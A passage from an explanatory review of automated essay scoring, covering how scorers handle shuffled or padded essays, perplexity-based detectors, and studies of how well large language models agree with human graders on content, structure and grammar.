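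One defense is to include damaged essays in training. Kabra and colleagues trained scorers on equal numbers of original and altered essays, reducing each altered essay's target score by the average amount that people had taken off. The scorers improved only marginally. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against one kind of alteration often gave little protection against others, while combining several kinds gave more. This may explain the small improvement, though the scorers in that paper rank passages for search engines.

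Singla and colleagues preferred to flag suspicious essays for a person to read. Trigger words contributed about three times as much to the score as ordinary words, so the team trained a small LSTM on the words' contributions to detect added triggers. It was right 94.3% of the time on essays with trigger words it had not seen in training.

For shuffled or nonsensical essays they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For $n$ words, it is usually

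$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, on normal essays and flagged any essay with an unusual perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its words are to the model. If the model gives three successive words probabilities of .1, .2 and .05, the perplexity is 10. On three prompts this caught 98% to 100% of shuffled essays, but only 80% to 83% of essays with words replaced by near-synonyms. The shuffling test covered both sentences and words, and the published figures don't separate the two. Shuffled words are much easier to detect than shuffled sentences, since almost every word becomes unexpected.

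The filter also flagged between 0.4% and 0.9% of normal essays. In an exam with a million essays, that would be 4,000 to 9,000 sincere students, probably far more than the number who submit shuffled sentences. This error rate is tolerable if a person rereads the flagged essays, but not if the program gives them a zero.

In a small trial, 3 experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool a testing company's scorer. The detectors caught most nonsense, repetition and trigger words, but did poorly on bad grammar and on answers that repeated part of the question, both of which also occur in honest students' work.

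### What the tests can prove

A scorer trained only on sincere essays has almost no examples of scrambled sentence order to learn from. Its failure on shuffled essays shows that it could reach high agreement with human graders without using sentence order, which supports the old complaint that automated scoring neglects coherence. Incoherent essays by sincere students rarely look randomly shuffled. They more often leave out a reason or drift to another subject, so the failure on shuffled essays doesn't show how often the scorer misgrades them.

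Success on the shuffled-sentence test doesn't prove much about coherence either. In Farag and colleagues' experiment, the entity grid ranked originals above their shuffled copies 72% of the time, yet its scores on their own had agreed poorly with annotators' coherence ratings of examination essays. Detecting shuffled sentences is evidently easier than judging how well a student's ideas connect.

Results for the same model also vary between laboratories. Farag and colleagues found Taghipour and Ng's LSTM no better than guessing on shuffled essays. When Kabra and colleagues later tested it, it gave lower scores to 91% of essays with added text, 92% of those with deletions and 89% of those with other changes, including shuffling. The similar percentages for such different kinds of damage suggest that something common to all the altered essays lowered the scores, perhaps the way the researchers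 processed the text.

Essay-scoring researchers could help to settle this by using the control in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), which tests measures of machine-written text. It compares each damaged text with harmless rewrites of the same original, and a measure passes only if it penalizes the damage more than the heaviest harmless rewrite. The damage includes reversed causes, contradictions and gradual changes of topic as well as shuffling, so it is closer to the faults of real essays than shuffling alone.

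Researchers could also damage one quality of an essay at a time, as *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of scorers based on large language models, does with answers from an English examination. To weaken cohesion, the study removed connectives such as "First of all" and split joined sentences, but kept the vocabulary and the grammar of each sentence. Two trained graders, working separately, compared each original with its damaged version and named the quality that had been damaged. They were right for all 104 damaged essays, which covered several qualities. This confirms that the damage was recognizable, but the graders were not asked how many points each essay should lose for it.

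## Do large language models judge content and structure?

BERT and the LSTMs learned to grade from scored essays, with no description of what a score meant. With an LLM, the user can put the rubric in the instructions, including its criteria for developed reasons and clear transitions. The model can then grade responses to an essay prompt even if nobody has graded any essays on it.

In tests that score each trait separately, LLMs agree with human graders on content and structure roughly as well as on grammar. But the agreement is often too low for a model to grade alone, and a score labeled "coherence" may largely reflect a general impression of the essay.

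### How a language model grades

Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, use typical instructions, which give the model a role on an educational research team, followed by the essay prompt, the task, the student's essay and the answer format. The model writes an analysis and ends with a grade, which a second LLM extracts.

To score a single trait, researchers often change little except the rubric. The prompts for cohesion and organization in *Context is Enough* (2025) both tell the model that it is "an annotator highly competent in grading English essays" and supply a rubric, a topic and an essay. There is also a note about the placeholders that replace names in one corpus, but only the rubric indicates which trait to score.

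An LLM writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose that when it reaches the grade, it gives a probability of .50 to 3, .35 to 4 and .15 to 2. Researchers often set the program to take the most likely token, in which case the essay gets a 3.

The user can also include a few graded essays in the instructions as examples, which doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights and usually needs hundreds or thousands of graded essays. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Su and Liu, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and takes the grade directly from the probabilities of the score tokens.

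Their training adds a distance penalty to the ordinary error, which is large if the model gives the human grade a low probability. The penalty depends on the distance between the human grade and the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the human grade is 4, and one model splits its probability equally between 4 and 3 while another splits it equally between 4 and 0. Both have an ordinary error of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. But their average scores are 3.5 and 2, so their distance penalties are 0.125 and 1.5. Like QWK, the distance penalty penalizes large misses much more than small ones.

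Another approach asks an unmodified LLM for several trait scores, combines them and stretches the totals to fit the grading scale. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) credits Lee and colleagues with showing on ASAP that this greatly improves ChatGPT and open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. If the totals in a batch run from 12 to 20 and the scale from 1 to 6, an essay with a total of 17 gets

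$$1 + 5 \times \frac{17-12}{20-12} = 4.1$$

The same essay would get a 6 in a batch where no other total was higher than 17. That is a serious problem for an examination, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on the other essays in the batch.

### Agreement from 0.00 to 0.97

In an early test, Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023) had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, grade 12,100 TOEFL essays without graded examples. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, give the model's QWK as .39, or .62 with hand-made linguistic features added. They also cite a 2023 test on short essays by language learners, in which GPT-4 came close to human agreement only with graded examples and even then did worse than a conventional trained scorer.

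By December 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had synthesized 65 such studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. QWK values from 38 of the studies ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and correlations from 22 others ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Most of the QWK values were above 0.30, but many were below the customary threshold of 0.70.

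Li and colleagues didn't average the results across studies because the studies reported them too differently. Some gave only their best figure, while others gave an average or a range. Li and colleagues suspect that computer scientists, who try to optimize a model, more often report the best case. Results also varied widely within studies. One reported QWK values from .03 to .59, depending on the model, instructions and corpus.

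Li and colleagues report that agreement tended to be higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, with detailed rubrics and example essays, and on standard corpora such as ASAP, but they did not test these tendencies. They also wanted to record whether each study fine-tuned its model, but too many reports were unclear. The range from 0.00 to 0.97 may therefore mix models trained on graded essays with models given only a few lines of instructions.

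The synthesis provides little evidence about current models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, while Claude appeared in five and Gemini in three. The synthesis also provides little evidence about how models judge content, since only seven studies used essays written to show knowledge of a subject.

### Telling the model to reward length

Hou and colleagues tried to improve the grades LLMs give essays by adding ten measurements of each essay to the prompt, including the numbers of words, unique words, sentences, characters, nouns and long words. They also told the model that higher values usually went with higher grades.

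On ASAP, this raised the average QWK of Mistral 7B, a small open model released in 2023, from .454 to .492. It also helped slightly on ELLIPSE, a corpus of about 6,500 essays by English learners in American schools, where QWK rose from .454 to .468. It didn't help GPT-4, whose QWK on ASAP fell from .499 to .488.

Nearly all ten numbers increase with essay length. Mistral improved most on the letters about computers, where its QWK rose from .254 to .423. Human graders reward length on ASAP, so telling the model to do the same brought its grades closer to theirs. A small LLM can thus use Page's proxes, but the method gives it no new information about how the essay's ideas connect.

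### Newer models on university work

In March 2026, Corsi and colleagues had three more recent models mark 761 assignments by psychology undergraduates at three British universities. The models marked from 0 to 100 without graded examples. The researchers compared 27 versions of the instructions on 153 assignments, chose the best version for each model, and tested it on the other 608. These are the QWK values against the universities' own marks:

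| Model | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .609 | .282 | .345 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .493 | .334 | .409 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .484 | .318 | .378 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of the three at Cambridge and the worst at the other two universities. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the researchers couldn't measure how well human markers agreed. In earlier studies of British psychology degrees, the correlation between two markers' scores ranged from .47 to .93.

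All three models gave marks in too narrow a range. When human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. Averaged over the models, assignments with a human mark below 50 got 11.6 points too many, and first-class assignments got 11.9 too few. Telling the models to avoid this did not make any of them more accurate. Spreading the marks out afterward raised QWK but also increased the average error, because it magnified the models' mistakes along with their correct distinctions.

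Combining the models didn't reliably beat the best single one either. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a mark is right.

The university's full rubric did not improve any model's scoring, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. This suggests that the models relied mainly on a general idea of good academic work even when they had the rubric.

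### Content and structure compared with grammar

Trait scores are the most direct evidence on whether LLMs neglect content and structure. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open models in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. The best was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024), which they gave only the trait names and the scale. On ELLIPSE, its agreement with human raters (QWK) was .566 for cohesion but only .203 for grammar, the reverse of what critics of automated scoring would expect.

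But the difference is mostly one of strictness. The model's grammar scores were about a point lower than the human ones on a five-point scale, while its cohesion scores were nearly the same on average. QWK penalizes such a constant gap. If $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_M$ are the standard deviations of the human and model scores, and $b$ is the average gap, then

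$$\mathrm{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,\sigma_H\,\sigma_M}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_M^2+b^2}$$

For grammar, the published figures are $\sigma_H = 0.69$, $\sigma_M = 0.54$ and $b = -1.04$. The denominator is then 1.85, and solving for $r$ gives 0.203 × 1.85 / (2 × 0.69 × 0.54) = .50. The same calculation gives the values in the last column. DREsS is another large collection of essays by learners of English.

| Corpus and trait | QWK | Average gap, model minus human | Correlation implied by the formula |
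|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, cohesion | .57 | −0.12 | .58 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | .41 | −0.48 | .55 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | .22 | −1.05 | .52 |
| ELLIPSE, grammar | .20 | −1.04 | .50 |
| DREsS, language | .46 | −0.50 | .56 |
| DREsS, organization | .39 | −0.24 | .42 |
| DREsS, content | .39 | +0.18 | .42 |

The correlations are approximate because Kucia and colleagues averaged their figures over two parts of each corpus. By this measure, the model ranked the ELLIPSE essays only slightly better on cohesion than on grammar, and it ranked the DREsS essays better on language than on organization or content. A teacher could correct the harsh grammar scores by adding a point to each, but adding a constant to the organization scores would not improve their ranking.

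Detailed instructions had mixed effects. Adding full descriptions of each score level lowered the QWK for cohesion from .57 to .41. For a single holistic score on ASAP 2.0 essays, it raised the QWK from .53 to .60.

Graded examples seem more useful for structure. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) tested four open models on 101 school-leaving examinations in German. Each examination has two texts, and the national rubric has separate grades for content, structure, language norms and style. Only Llama 3.3 70B was usable. Mixtral gave nearly every text the middle grade.

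Given only the rubric, Llama had a QWK of .09 for the structure of the longer text. It then graded three example texts, the best, an average one and the worst, and received the correct grades after each attempt. Its QWK rose to .55 for structure, from .39 to .49 for content and from .41 to .50 for language norms. The examples evidently conveyed something about the examiners' standard for structure that the rubric had not.

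The size of the improvement is uncertain. Only one teacher graded each examination, and scanning errors may have looked like students' mistakes. Two runs with the same three examples for the longer text had QWK values of .36 and .50 for language norms, so differences of this size can occur by chance. On the shorter texts, no criterion in the same run with examples had a QWK above .30. The best method matched the teacher's final grade, on a five-point scale, in only 32.8% of cases.

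Zhang and colleagues supply two more comparisons. They report their own fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ASAP, and the published results of CAFES, a 2025 pipeline of off-the-shelf models, on essays about charts and diagrams. These are the QWK values, alongside the Austrian ones:

| Model and essays | Content or argument | Organization | Coherence | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Austrian longer texts, rubric only | .39 | .09 | – | .41 |
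| Llama 3.3 70B, the same texts, with graded examples | .49 | .55 | – | .50 |
| CAFES, essays about charts | .37 | .48 | .52 | .57 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, ASAP | .74 | .69 | – | .66 |

For ASAP, the grammar column shows the trait "conventions", and for CAFES the first column shows clarity of argument. Fine-tuning raised agreement on content above .70, though any program that predicts the overall grade well has an advantage on the ASAP trait scores.

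These results don't show the consistent weakness on organization that Page found in PEG. CAFES did worst on argument, but its agreement on coherence was only slightly below its agreement on grammar. Human raters also find coherence hard to score. In *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2026), two annotators agreed less on coherence than on any of nine other traits, with a QWK of .66.

### Separate judgments or one impression?

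A model could get all of these results by forming one overall judgment and repeating it under different names. *Inside the Scorer* tests this by changing the numbers a model computes internally as it grades. It uses 25 small open models with up to about 10 billion parameters and 75 graded answers from a Taiwanese examination in English.

The researchers started with good answers and copies damaged in one quality, such as grammar or cohesion. They subtracted the model's average internal numbers for the damaged copies from those for the originals to get a "direction" for that quality. On the longer tasks, these directions were partly distinct. The directions for cohesion and grammar had a similarity of .39, where 1 would mean identical directions, and those for grammar and relevance of argument were nearly unrelated.

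The researchers then added a direction representing one quality, such as grammar or vocabulary, to a model's activations while it scored a damaged answer. If the model scored each quality separately, the grammar direction should raise the score of an answer with damaged grammar much more than the vocabulary direction does. The matching direction's advantage was only about 2% of the effect, and the researchers detected no advantage in the ten comparisons reliable enough to test. The models therefore had some information about separate qualities but used it much like a single measure of writing quality.

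These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and much larger models might distinguish the qualities better. Human raters also let their overall opinion of an essay influence their trait scores, so a model trained on human grades may do the same.

Corsi and colleagues found signs that the newer models respond more to wording than human markers do. They computed 33 measures of each assignment's language and length and reduced them to six components. These components and the university together explained between 32.0% and 36.5% of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11.1% for human marks. Random error in human marks accounts for part of the difference. If two markers correlated at only .47, the lowest of the published figures, correcting for this error would raise 11.1% to about 24%, still below the figures for the models.

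The component for length and information density predicted both human and machine marks, while sentence complexity predicted only machine marks. The component that included cohesion predicted neither. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports a similar contrast in French examination essays. On essays where human raters disagreed, automated scores still followed linguistic features, while the raters seemed to use other information as well.

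### Padding, length and sentence order

Repeating paragraphs used to raise an e-rater score. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tried this and other tricks on a scorer that uses GPT-5 models to rate features of an answer, which a regression then combines. The test asks students how they would handle a situation, such as a dispute between the leaders of a group project. The researchers altered 545 answers, scored from 1 to 5:

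| Version | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence restating the situation added | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 66 | 3.28 |
| Answer to another question about the same skill | – | 2.38 |
| Answer to a question about a different skill | – | 1.69 |

Repetition lowered the score slightly. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, repetition had raised the scores of a transformer-based scorer by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale. Off-topic answers lost much more, though only 35% of the answers about a different skill got the minimum score of 1. The stock sentence raised the score a little, so coaching might still improve scores.

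Spelling and sentence complexity also had almost no effect on this scorer's results, as its designers intended. Random errors in up to 30% of the characters hardly changed the average score. The scorer clearly responds to content, but Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and answers of about 54 words are too short to test structure well.

On full-length essays, LLMs don't consistently reward length more than people do. Kucia and colleagues found that on ASAP 2.0, word count correlated at .71 with human scores but only .47 with scores from Llama 3.1 70B. On DREsS the correlations were nearly equal, at .37 for human scores and .39 for the model's. On ELLIPSE the model's was higher, at .33 against .18 for human scores.

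There is less evidence on sentence order. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* tests Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026. Shuffling more sentences made the model's internal representation of a text differ more from its representation of harmless rewrites. Coherence errors also made the model more likely to output the word "incoherent".

The model did not grade student essays, though, and a model can detect disorder without lowering a grade by much. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 test, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 deducted very little for shuffled sentences. Having current models and trained graders score the same shuffled essays would show whether newer models deduct about as much as people do.

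Summarizing essays before scoring them could hide poor organization. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (Hua, 2026) used three GPT-5 models to shorten ASAP 2.0 essays for scorers with a 512-token limit. The summaries by GPT-5 mini led to the best agreement with human grades. Summaries preserved less of the information in high-scoring essays. An LLM also writes its own links between a student's points, so a disconnected essay could reach the scorer as a smooth paragraph.

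### How testing companies use LLMs

Some testing companies use LLMs without letting them decide a whole grade. *Inside the Scorer* describes some arrangements in which human raters have the final say and others in which people define the features that a program measures. The Duolingo English Test, an online examination for learners of English, divides writing ability into parts and lets an LLM's rating affect only the part it belongs to. A 2026 report on the test warns that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

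If the rating for content carries 20% of the total and the LLM rates content one point too high, the total rises by only 0.2 points, and an examiner can see where the error came from. Walsh and Ivan's scorer works similarly, with weights from a regression on 26,571 answers that trained people had rated. The test it scores is meant mainly for feedback during a course, where a wrong score does less harm than in an admissions test.

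Both designs resemble e-rater, with an LLM supplying some of the features. A fixed weight limits the damage from a bad rating, but it can't ensure that a coherence rating measures coherence. Checking that still requires comparing the ratings with human trait scores and testing them on essays in which only the connections between ideas have changed.

GRE scoring, as ETS described it in 2020, has a different safeguard, a human reader for every essay. If an LLM replaced e-rater there, the human reader could remain and still notice an argument that doesn't follow.
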